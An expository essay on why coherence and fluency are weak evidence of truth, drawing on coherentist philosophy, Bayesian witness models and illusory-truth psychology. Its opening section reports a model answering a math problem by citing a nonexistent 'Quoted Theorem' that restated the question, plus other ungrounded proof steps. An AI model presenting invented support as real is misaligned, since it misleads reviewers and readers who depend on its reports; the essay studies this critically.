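# Internal coherence as a misleading signal in AI-generated scientific claims

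## What does it mean for a scientific claim to be coherent but ungrounded?

Most readers of a scientific paper cannot repeat the experiment, but they can check whether the abstract matches the tables, whether the conclusion follows from the results, and whether the cited work fits the argument. Philosophers have long argued over how far this kind of coherence is evidence of truth. The question now matters in practice because language models write scientific papers and mathematical proofs. Some of these texts are coherent throughout but rest on a measurement, a source or a step of reasoning that does not exist.

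A case from June 2026 shows this on a small scale. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gave four AI systems ten problems with no published solutions and recruited thirty specialists to referee the answers. Problem 4, by the MIT geometer Larry Guth, concerns two four-dimensional boxes with side lengths R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄ and S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. Suppose a map carries the first box onto the second, boundary to boundary, covering it once and never enlarging the area of any surface. The task was to prove that, for some constant k, if R₁ is at most kS₁, then the first box must be large in one of two ways: either R₃R₄ exceeds kS₃S₄, or the volume R₁R₂R₃R₄ exceeds kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄.

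The answer from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro contained a "Quoted Theorem", credited to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth himself. The desired result followed immediately and validly from this theorem. But the theorem essentially restated the problem. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cited paper contains no such statement, and all three referees noticed.

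The citation had the right author, the right subject and the number of a real proposition, but that proposition did not supply what the proof needed. *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles* (Guth, 2007) contains a Proposition 9.1, in an appendix of minor generalizations. It bounds the size of a shape from below when some open subset of that shape maps onto a box without enlarging volumes of a given dimension. Problem 4 is about maps defined on the whole box. In a statement he registered before the test, Guth called the subset version a simpler problem that was already solved, and said that the novelty of his new proof was a way to tell the two apart.

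OpenAI had instructed the model to give "complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements" and not to return until it had a complete proof. The answer complied in form. A rival system called ProofCouncil made some real progress on the same problem, reduced the rest to an inequality it could not justify, and made clear that the main result remained unproved. First Proof rejected both answers, but ProofCouncil's was better mathematics, even with its visible gap.

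### Consistency, coherence, fluency and grounding

A text is *internally consistent* when no part of it contradicts another. This standard is easy to meet, even for claims that have nothing to do with one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of three consistent but unrelated beliefs: that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that tomorrow is Wednesday.

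A set of statements has *coherence* when its parts are consistent and support one another, by explaining or implying each other. Philosophers developed the idea for a person's beliefs, but it carries over easily to the statements in a paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik J. Olsson (2025), compares several definitions. A. C. Ewing required each member of a coherent set to follow logically from the rest, while C. I. Lewis required only that the rest make it more probable. Suppose that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these facts follows logically from the others, but each makes the others more likely, so the set is coherent by Lewis's definition but not by Ewing's.

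Most empirical papers are coherent in Lewis's sense. The ChatGPT answer to Problem 4 meets Ewing's much stricter test, because the theorem it quotes and its conclusion are essentially equivalent, so each follows from the other. But this mutual support gives no reason to believe either one, since each only restates the other.

*Fluency* is how easily a reader takes in a text, and the feeling that this ease produces. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so a proof that is fluent to a specialist may be impenetrable to a student.

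A claim is *coherent but ungrounded* when it fits the surrounding text but lacks the support described there. *Grounding* is a claim's connection to that support, which may be an experiment that somebody ran, a source that contains the claim, or a step that follows logically. A true claim can be ungrounded. The statement in Problem 4 is true, and Guth has a proof of it, but ChatGPT's answer was ungrounded because the support it described was missing.

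These properties don't always occur together, as the other First Proof answers show. The referees found ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 lucid and readable, but it lacked the most crucial step, so it was fluent but ungrounded. The reverse happened on Problem 6, where all three referees accepted a proof from a system built at UCLA as correct and complete, though one warned that it was hard to check line by line. Eric Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that some correct answers were so clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

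A claim can be grounded even when the text around it is inconsistent. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 1 included an overview of its strategy that one referee thought misleading at best and possibly false, but the proof was still correct because nothing in it depended on the overview. A paper can also be fluent but inconsistent, for example if it reads well throughout but gives 40 enrolled patients in its methods section and 43 in its results.

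The First Proof editors built some of this separation into the grading by telling referees not to rate a comprehensible and correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations.

### How grounding goes missing

Five kinds of failure matter for scientific texts.

1. Invented data. A table gives blood-pressure readings from patients whom nobody enrolled.
2. An invented source. The bibliography lists an article, complete with authors, journal and page numbers, that no one wrote.
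3. A real source that does not contain the claim. Problem 4 belongs here. More often the source contains something weaker: Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, describes models citing a real result as though it were stronger than it is. In its answer to Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", that is, with possible exceptions on a set of measure zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem.
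4. A step that does not follow. A Princeton system's answer to Problem 6 ran without error through the definitions and an easy case, then reached its conclusion by way of a claim that it did nothing to justify.
5. An experiment that differs from its description. The methods section reports a test on fresh data, while the code ran the test on the same data that the researchers had used for training.

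A skilled, patient reader can find a faulty step in an argument by reading the paper. To catch an invented reference, the reader has to search for it, and to catch a misreported one, they have to check the relevant passage in the cited work. Invented data and misdescribed experiments are harder to detect because, if the numbers are consistent, the reader needs the raw data, code or logs.

### The writer and the reviewer

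A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process, so each piece of a proof or paper depends on everything before it. This procedure favours continuations that fit the preceding text. After the words "by Proposition 9.1 of" and the title of a geometry paper, a probable continuation is the kind of statement that such papers contain and the argument requires. The paper may not actually contain that statement. The model can draw on what it retained from training, or open the paper if the surrounding software lets it, but the sentence will read the same either way.

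*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions when they are unsure, producing plausible answers that are usually called "hallucinations" when they come from a model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that later training on human ratings can make the problem worse, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), but those that remain can disorient an expert, because people who know a subject's vocabulary usually understand some of the subject too. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organizers, told Howlett that one is tempted to say no human who knew what all the words meant would make such a mistake.

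Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor sends the manuscript to a few peer reviewers, specialists who usually work unpaid and take the time from their own research. They see the text, figures and references, and sometimes the data and code, but not the laboratory, the notebooks or the discarded runs. They judge a description of the work and largely trust that the work happened.

Mathematicians are better placed to check such claims because most of the evidence for a proof is on the page. The exception is any result taken from elsewhere, and the Problem 4 answer failed on one of these. Reviewers still need time. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* puts the review of a typical proof at half a year or more. First Proof did most of its reviewing in two days, with two or three experts on each answer and animal names replacing the names of the systems. The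 fault in Problem 4 was about as easy to spot as such a fault can be, since the supposed theorem matched the question and its supposed source was by the man who had set the question.

An AI research system is software in which language models plan a study, write and run its code, and draft the paper. The software passes one model's output to another for criticism, then sends it back for another attempt. ProofCouncil, built mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, does something similar for mathematics. It relies mostly on GPT-5.5 Pro but also uses models from Google and Anthropic. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system cost about $350 per problem and got six of ten problems right, apart from minor revisions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that it passed nine of ten new problems in October 2026.

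In an empirical field, such a system also runs experiments, which leave behind a *run record* of code, logs and intermediate outputs. The same model may have produced both the record and the paper, but the paper is still a new piece of writing and can depart from the record without any visible sign. A reviewer who receives only the paper can't check it against the record.

### How much coherence is worth

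Philosophers call the basic difficulty the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among the parts of a system, so it is unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside. A related objection is that any coherent system could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it. For example, anyone willing to invent data can write two flawless reports of the same drug trial, one in which the drug works and one in which it does not. Even philosophers who put great weight on coherence have mostly taken this problem seriously. As Olsson explains, they tend to give a special role to beliefs close to experience, which lets in some information from outside the system.

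Incoherence still counts against a claim. The Princeton system's answer to Problem 4 stated two inequalities. A referee observed that multiplying every side of both boxes by c multiplies the left-hand sides by c⁴ and the right-hand sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size. This error can be found without consulting another paper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coherence and incoherence are contraries, so a set of statements may be neither, like the three about Joan, arithmetic and Wednesday. One can therefore hold that incoherence disqualifies a claim without holding that coherence establishes it.

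Still, if incoherence counts against a claim, coherence must count at least slightly in its favour. How much it counts depends on how much more common coherence is in scientific texts whose central claims have the support they describe than in texts whose claims lack it. The difference is large when writers without support usually contradict themselves, and a coherent paper is then some evidence for its claims. But if those writers can produce a coherent paper as easily as anyone else, the difference shrinks towards nothing, and more coherence of the same kind does not restore it.

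## When is coherence evidence that a claim is true?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives an exact answer. Call a claim *sound* if it is true and has the support its text describes, and *unsound* otherwise. A reader starts with some probability that the claim is sound, finds the paper coherent, and should then hold that

P(sound | coherent) = P(coherent | sound) × P(sound) / P(coherent),

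where the upright bar means "given that". The same rule gives P(unsound | coherent). Dividing the first by the second removes P(coherent), which is hard to estimate, and leaves

P(sound | coherent) / P(unsound | coherent) = [P(sound) / P(unsound)] × [P(coherent | sound) / P(coherent | unsound)].

The posterior odds that a claim is sound equal the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a sound claim is to be coherent than an unsound one.

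An example with invented figures shows how the chance that a claim is sound depends on that ratio. Suppose half the claims in a pile of papers are sound, so the prior odds are even. If 90% of the sound claims and 30% of the unsound ones come in coherent papers, the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 1, and a claim in a coherent paper has a 75% chance of being sound. Now suppose unsound papers become more coherent, until 90% of the unsound claims come in coherent papers too. The ratio falls to 1, and a claim in a coherent paper has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as any claim in the pile.

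The base rate also matters. If one claim in ten is sound to begin with, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the chance that a coherent claim is sound to only 25%.

When coherence stops being useful evidence, so does incoherence. With the first set of rates, the odds that an incoherent paper's claim is sound are 0.1 to 0.7, or a 12.5% chance. With the second set, the chance is 50%, because writers with sound claims and writers with unsound ones contradict themselves equally often. A contradiction still proves that some statement in the paper is false, but it no longer helps the reader guess whether the central claim is sound.

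### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have mostly studied this question using examples of witness testimony. In 1946, C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One witness's report would not be convincing alone, but their agreement is good evidence, because a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories. Lewis compared the chance of false witnesses agreeing to that of drawing the one white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

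Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modeled this in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003). Each witness has a hit rate p, the probability of reporting a claim when it is true, and a false-report rate q, the probability of reporting it when it is false. The witnesses are independent if each one's report depends only on the fact it describes, not on other reports or facts. All n independent witnesses then report a true claim with probability pⁿ and a false one with probability qⁿ, so their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (p/q)ⁿ.

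If the other witnesses instead copy the first, they will give the same report whether it is true or false, so each extra report multiplies the odds by 1. The total factor stays at p/q however many witnesses there are.

Take a claim with a prior probability of 0.1, and witnesses with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. These figures are also invented.

| Reports | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
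| One | 4 | 31% |
| Three, independent | 64 | 88% |
| Three, where the second and third each have an even chance of copying the first | 9 | 50% |
| Three, where the second and third copy the first | 4 | 31% |

If witnesses are equally likely to report a claim whether it is true or false (p = q), their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them agree. If they never report a false claim (q = 0), one report settles the matter and further agreement adds nothing. Coherence is useful only between these extremes, when witnesses are better than chance but fallible.

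Reports can be independent in this sense and still be related. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that one honest report that Robert is a professional criminal should make us expect another report that he owns a gun. The reports are independent as long as they are connected by the facts about Robert and not by the witnesses talking to each other.

Sources can also fail to be independent without talking to each other. Bovens and Hartmann describe a murder case in which one source reports a killer in a butler's jacket, a second reports a kitchen knife, and a third reports an affair between the butler and the victim's wife. The reports fit together. But suppose that all three sources saw only the jacket, and that the second and third inferred the rest and reported their inferences as facts. Then all three reports rest on one observation, and the fit between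 them adds no evidence that the story is true.

### Can agreement create credibility?

In 1985, Laurence BonJour used Lewis's example of the witnesses to defend coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Lewis had held that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour thought the example showed instead that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will force us to conclude that they are telling the truth, even if no report deserved any trust on its own.

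Under the model's conditions, Lewis is right that coherence can amplify credibility but can't create it. If a report has no credibility of its own, p = q, so the ratio p/q is 1, and multiplying 1 by itself any number of times still gives 1. Olsson, generalizing a proof by Michael Huemer, showed that the same holds when two witnesses report different but related facts.

One way to resist the proof is to reject its definition of independence, as Huemer himself later did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He proposed that, given the first report, the second need only be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Two reports can then be informative together even if neither is informative alone. But this assumes that witnesses agree more readily about truths than about falsehoods. In *Against Coherence* (2006), his review of a book by Olsson, Huemer concedes that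 it is no clearer how a coherentist could justify this assumption than the original ones.

Lewis was also too optimistic in writing that the initial credibility of a memory or a report "does not need to be assigned", so long as it is above zero. Olsson objects that the final probability depends on exactly how credible the reports were. In the example above, three witnesses with p/q = 4 raised the probability of a claim from 10% to 88%. If p/q is only 1.1, three witnesses raise it to 13%, and it takes 44 to reach 88%. A reader who knows only that the witnesses are better than chance can't tell which of these cases applies.

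BonJour's full theory also had an Observation Requirement, which says that a justified system of beliefs must include the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous, uninferred beliefs are highly reliable. Olsson suspects that all the justification in the theory came from this requirement rather than from coherence. BonJour later moved away from coherentism.

### Can more coherence make a story less probable?

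Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that adding beliefs to make a set more coherent often makes the whole set less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The twin explains the sighting, so the larger set of beliefs is more coherent, but it is less likely to be true as a whole because each added belief could be false.

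Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted the proof but argued that a coherentist should care about the truth of each belief rather than of the whole set. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that the argument ignores the fact that somebody reported the twin. A new statement brings new evidence, which may outweigh the added risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a simpler story to explain the dispute. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These statements seem to conflict until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose that Tweety is a pet, and that 1% of pets are penguins, 1% are other flightless birds, 49% are birds that fly and 49% are flightless animals other than birds. Before anyone speaks, the probability that Jane's and Carl's statements are both true is 2%, and the probability that all three statements are true is 1%, so Klein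 and Warfield are right so far.

For the probability after the reports, Bovens and Hartmann derive a general formula. Let a₀ be the prior probability that none of the statements is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on, and let x = q/p. For independent and equally reliable witnesses, the probability that all n statements are true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 as before, the probability that Jane's and Carl's reports are both true is 7.5%. Adding Rick's report raises the probability that the whole story is true to 13.6%, because his evidence outweighs the extra risk of error in a more detailed story.

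But this depends on Rick having looked at Tweety. If he only heard the other two and suggested a penguin to reconcile them, his statement adds no new evidence. The probability that all three statements are true is then 3.8%, half the probability that the first two are true. Klein and Warfield's conclusion is correct for explanations that somebody adds only to make a story fit.

### The impossibility results

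In the witness model, agreement makes a claim more likely to be true when the witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable. Philosophers call a measure of coherence *truth conducive* if, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is always more likely to be true. Two theorems show that no measure of coherence is truth conducive.

One possible measure of coherence divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the witnesses say the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji's measure instead divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. It is higher when the witnesses agree on something more specific, so two witnesses who both name Steve score higher than two who both say "Steve, Martin or David".

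Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, don't need to choose between such measures. They prove that four conditions can't all hold, even for independent and equally reliable witnesses:

- *Separability*: more coherent information deserves more belief, other things being equal.
- *Holism*: coherence applies to sets of any size.
- *Ordering*: for any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
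- *Probabilism*: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements.

The proof uses two sets of three statements, with the same prior probability of being wholly true.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true after reports, x = 0.1 | All true after reports, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 61% | 17% |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 65% | 15% |

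With good witnesses (x = 0.1), the main risk is a single false report, and the first set is more vulnerable to it. With poor witnesses (x = 0.5), two false reports become a real possibility, and the second set is then less likely to be true. So which set is more likely to be true depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Coherence depends only on what the witnesses said, so whichever set we call more coherent will be less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

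Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, needs only two witnesses who report the same thing. Each is either perfectly reliable or useless, and we don't know which. A useless witness makes the report with a probability equal to the prior probability h of the thing reported. If r is the probability that a witness is reliable, agreement raises the probability of the report from h to

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

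When witnesses agree on a story, its probability depends on its prior and on r, the prior probability that each witness is reliable. If r is 0.01, agreement raises a story with a prior of 0.1 to 12% and one with a prior of 0.01 to 4%. If r is 0.1, the first rises to 33% and the second to 60%. The less likely story ends up more probable in the second case because unreliable witnesses would rarely agree on it by chance, so agreement suggests that the witnesses are reliable. Shogenji's measure ranks the less likely story as more coherent at both values of r, so its ranking is wrong when r is 0.01, while the opposite ranking would be wrong when r is 0.1.

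Olsson assumes that the reports are individually credible and independent, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of their contents. He also assumes that a fair comparison holds fixed only the factors that can vary separately from coherence, which allows the prior probability to differ between the cases. Bovens and Hartmann's result holds even when the prior is fixed, but only for sets of three or more reports. They show that the conflict does not arise for pairs.

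### What defenders of coherence reply

Bovens and Hartmann themselves give up Ordering, the assumption that any two sets of claims can be ranked by coherence. They say that some sets are clearly more coherent than others, but that for many pairs there is no fact about which is more coherent. This modest concession still allows the ordinary judgement that a patient's symptoms fit together when they all point to one disease.

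Others dispute what must be held fixed for a fair comparison. If we hold fixed the prior probability of each separate statement, Shogenji's measure rises and falls with the probability that all of them are true. Olsson refuses to hold those priors fixed because they are not independent of coherence. Huemer replies with an arithmetic example. Let G = 2E + F and F = D + E. F plainly contributes to G, yet if D goes from 2 to 4 while E goes from 2 to 1, F rises from 4 to 5 and G falls from 8 to 7. By Olsson's standard, F would not count as conducive to G. The example is a good one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that if defenders hold enough things fixed, coherence becomes truth conducive by definition.

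A third reply is that coherence can be a useful rule of thumb even though the theorems are correct. Staffan Angere's simulations found that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence goes with higher probability in most cases. But the simulations belong to the same debate about favourable conditions, and they don't show that coherence is evidence of truth when the reports are neither independent nor credible.

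Paul Thagard rejects the probabilistic approach. In his theory of explanatory coherence, a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and with other hypotheses that help to explain the same thing. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the less strongly its parts cohere. Contradictory statements conflict, and so do rival explanations. The goal is to divide all the statements into accepted and rejected so that, as often as possible, cohering statements fall in the same group and conflicting ones in different groups.

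Thagard's *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge* (2007) argues that coherence of this kind leads to at least approximate truth if, over time, a theory explains more phenomena and its explanations become deeper. This is a fairer picture of how scientists use coherence than the example of two witnesses naming Steve. Ted Poston has argued that the proof against BonJour is an artefact of probability theory and does not count against Thagard's view. Olsson doubts that appealing to explanations makes possible what the proof rules out.

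However, Thagard's theory includes a principle of Data Priority, under which statements that describe observations have some acceptability of their own. Thagard therefore agrees with Lewis in starting from something other than coherence, which is the point that matters most for a scientific paper.

### When one writer produces all the statements

Lewis saw that his argument fails when all the statements come from one author. He said that a coherent set of statements is no evidence of fact if someone has made it up "out of whole cloth, the way a novelist writes a novel". The statements in a single paper may support one another, but they are not independent testimony.

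The likelihood ratio for the whole paper is a product, with one factor for each statement:

P(statement | earlier statements, claim sound) / P(statement | earlier statements, claim unsound).

This factor is p/q for an independent witness and 1 for a copyist. For a writer, it depends on how hard it is to invent a next sentence that fits the earlier ones. Someone who invents a clinical trial by hand may forget that 43 patients can't yield a success rate of exactly 50%, and the difficulty of avoiding such mistakes keeps the factor a little above 1. A person or program that checks every new sentence against the earlier ones and revises it until it fits brings the factor down towards 1.

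Independence is the first premise to fail. The writer knows what the earlier sentences say, so the next false statement comes from the few that match them, not at random from a vast number of possibilities as with Lewis's marbles. Individual credibility can fail too. If the writer would have put the same number in the table whatever the experiment showed, or without any experiment, then p = q for that number. Both theorems assume independence and individual credibility, and even then a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true.

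Coherence also depends on who makes the statements, not only on their contents. Huemer observes that one witness can't make an improbable story much more coherent by telling it several times, while several witnesses who each tell it once provide an impressive example of coherence, even though the statements are the same in both cases. A result repeated in a paper's abstract, results section and conclusion likewise comes from a single source, so the repetition adds little coherence.

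Thagard's principle of Data Priority gives descriptions of observations some initial acceptability. But a reader has only the description, and an invented blood-pressure reading looks like a real one, so it would get the same treatment. A writer who adds an explanation to smooth over an anomaly makes the paper more coherent but makes it less likely that everything in it is true, as in the case where Rick had never seen Tweety.

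A single-author paper can still be good evidence, because one honest writer can report readings from three separate instruments, and those readings remain independent. But the strength of the evidence then depends heavily on the writer's honesty. Suppose three instruments, each with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, all support the earlier claim with a prior of 0.1. If the writer is certain to have reported real readings, the probability of the claim rises to 88%. If there is a 1% chance that the writer invented all three readings, and would have made them agree whether or not the claim was true, the probability is only 76%. With a 10% chance of invention, it is 37%.

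More agreement makes this worse. If ten such instruments all agree, and there is the same 10% chance that the results were invented, the claim has only an 18% chance of being true. Ten real instruments that each miss one time in five would seldom all agree, while a writer inventing the results can make them agree every time. Past a certain point, perfect agreement is better evidence that the results were invented than that the claim is true.

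A language model's approval of a paper adds evidence only if the model's mistakes differ from the writer's, and researchers can measure how often two models err together. A check of the logs or the cited source has its own p and q, the rates at which sound and unsound papers pass it. Suppose, hypothetically, that sound papers pass such a check 95% of the time and unsound ones 20%. A pass then raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 83%, even if the paper's coherence provides no evidence.

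## Why do people read coherence and ease of reading as signs of truth?

Hardly any readers ask how easily an unsound paper could have been equally coherent, as Bayes' theorem would require. Instead, psychologists have found that people tend to believe what is easy to take in and grow more confident when the information in front of them fits together. These two habits usually operate at the same time, but researchers can study them separately. For example, a single trivia statement in dark ink is easy to read but has nothing to cohere with, while a jury can build a convincing story from testimony that was tedious to follow.

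### Repetition, print and rhyme

The first experiments on ease used repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave people 60 plausible but little-known statements, on topics including politics, sports and the arts, and had them rate how certain they were that each was true or false. People did this three times, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared every time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

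When the same experimenters repeat a sentence, they give no new evidence for it, because the repetition isn't independent of the first statement. The usual explanation for why people still find the repeated sentence more believable is fluency. The first reading makes the second one easier, and readers notice the ease but not its source, so they take it as a sign that the statement is true.

People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated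 statement will outscore a new one about 60% of the time.

The tendency to rate repeated statements as truer is small, but it has held up in stricter tests. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, agreed their hypotheses and methods with a journal before collecting data. They found the effect at every interval they tested, from a few minutes to a month, although it shrank with time. The average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. Most experiments repeat a statement three times at most, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions.

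The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first read a statement. Ye and colleagues estimated it at 0.47 when people simply read the statements the first time, and at only 0.10, which is compatible with no effect, when they had to judge whether each one was true. Questioning each claim on first reading therefore gives readers some protection, though it seems to wear off after about two days. Warning people that some statements would be false made no measurable difference, but cues that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average.

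People also differ in how repetition affects their beliefs. In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) examined 38,904 judgements by 1,105 people in eight data sets. Most people believed repeated statements more, but in five of the data sets a minority reliably believed them less. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, and found that a person's first score hardly predicted their second. An editor therefore could not use such a test to find reviewers who resist fluent prose.

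Repeating a statement makes it both more familiar and easier to read. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied the colour of the print to change only the ease of reading. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to see against a white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the easy-to-see statements true more often.

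The evidence for this well-known result is inconsistent. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, give its effect size as d = 0.13 (d is on a scale similar to that of g) and list results from later experiments that range from 0.12 to 1.65. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two more studies online. High contrast made statements easier to read, as shown by faster reading times, but participants believed these statements no more than the others.

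People may distinguish between different kinds of ease. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) varied print contrast and the repetition of content separately, paraphrasing repeated content so that the meaning was familiar but the wording was not. Repetition affected whether people thought a statement was true more than contrast did, while contrast had more effect on how attractive they thought it looked. A well-written paper is easy to read mostly because of its wording and content, so experiments on print are a poor guide to the effect of that ease, whatever their results.

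Making a message harder to take in can also arouse suspicion. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), blurring a synthetic video lowered the credibility of its message from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. But 126 viewers of the blurred version detected a digital alteration, compared with 22 viewers of the clear one, and people who detected an alteration tended to find the message less credible. Suspicion may therefore explain the drop better than the extra effort of taking in the message.

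Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked people to rate how accurately unfamiliar sayings describe human behaviour. Participants who read the rhyming "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" rated it higher than others rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The advantage of rhyming sayings shrank when the experimenters told people to separate a saying's poetry from its content. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review for people who write for patients, includes the finding in its practical advice. Petra Filkuková and Sven Hroar Klempe (2013) found a similar advantage for rhyming advertising slogans, but the effect of rhyme has been replicated far less often than the effect of repetition.

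### When ease is a reasonable guide

Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that it is often sensible to trust claims that are easy to process. As Silva and colleagues summarise the argument, people mostly say what they believe to be true, and a fact has only one true version but many possible false ones. A person will therefore probably hear the true date of an invention more often than any particular wrong one, so a date that sounds familiar is more likely to be right.

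Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that, until recently, polished writing usually took education and editing. It was hard for an incompetent writer to fake, so polish was a sign of competence, though an imperfect one.

If people have learned from experience to trust ease, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007). Participants first judged statements that were easy to judge, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each one whether they were right. The true statements were always in pale colours, which are harder to read, and the false ones in strong colours. The participants then judged obscure statements without feedback, and thought the pale ones more likely to be true. In another experiment, people given this colour training later distrusted repeated statements too.

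Silva and colleagues found limits to this relearning. Training people to associate repetition with falsehood worked less well than doing the same with colour. When the test statements varied in both colour and repetition, people who had learned to distrust strong colours still believed repeated statements more. Silva and colleagues suggest that a short training session cannot undo an association that everyday life has reinforced for years.

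These experiments support Reber and Unkelbach's view that people learn to trust ease of reading and can partly unlearn it. But Unkelbach's participants were told the right answer immediately after each judgement. Someone who reads scientific papers may wait years to find out that a result was wrong, and often never finds out. They could easily go on trusting polished prose long after it has become easy to produce.

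### Confidence from information that fits

The classic experiment on coherence is in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to predict students' college grades from two pairs of aptitude tests, one highly correlated and the other uncorrelated. The participants knew this, and also knew that every test predicted grades equally well. They were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair.

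When two tests are highly correlated, their scores usually agree, and people who predict grades from them become too confident because they take the agreement for confirmation. Kahneman and Tversky called this unwarranted confidence the *illusion of validity*. If each test has a correlation of v with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of r with each other, the best linear prediction from both explains a share 2v²/(1 + r) of the variation in grades. If v is 0.5, one test alone explains 25% of the variation. Two uncorrelated tests explain 50%, but two tests with a correlation of 0.8 explain only 28%, because the second mostly repeats the first.

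Coherence can make a story seem more probable than one of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the added detail fits the description of Linda, so it makes the story more coherent. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

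Critics have objected that the wording of such questions misleads people, and wording does matter. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the answers. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, that share fell to 25%. So people can avoid the mistake when the question helps them picture the groups.

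Expertise gave little protection against judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. The doctors ranked a combination of symptoms above its less likely member in 91% of cases. At a 1982 congress, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the story more coherent.

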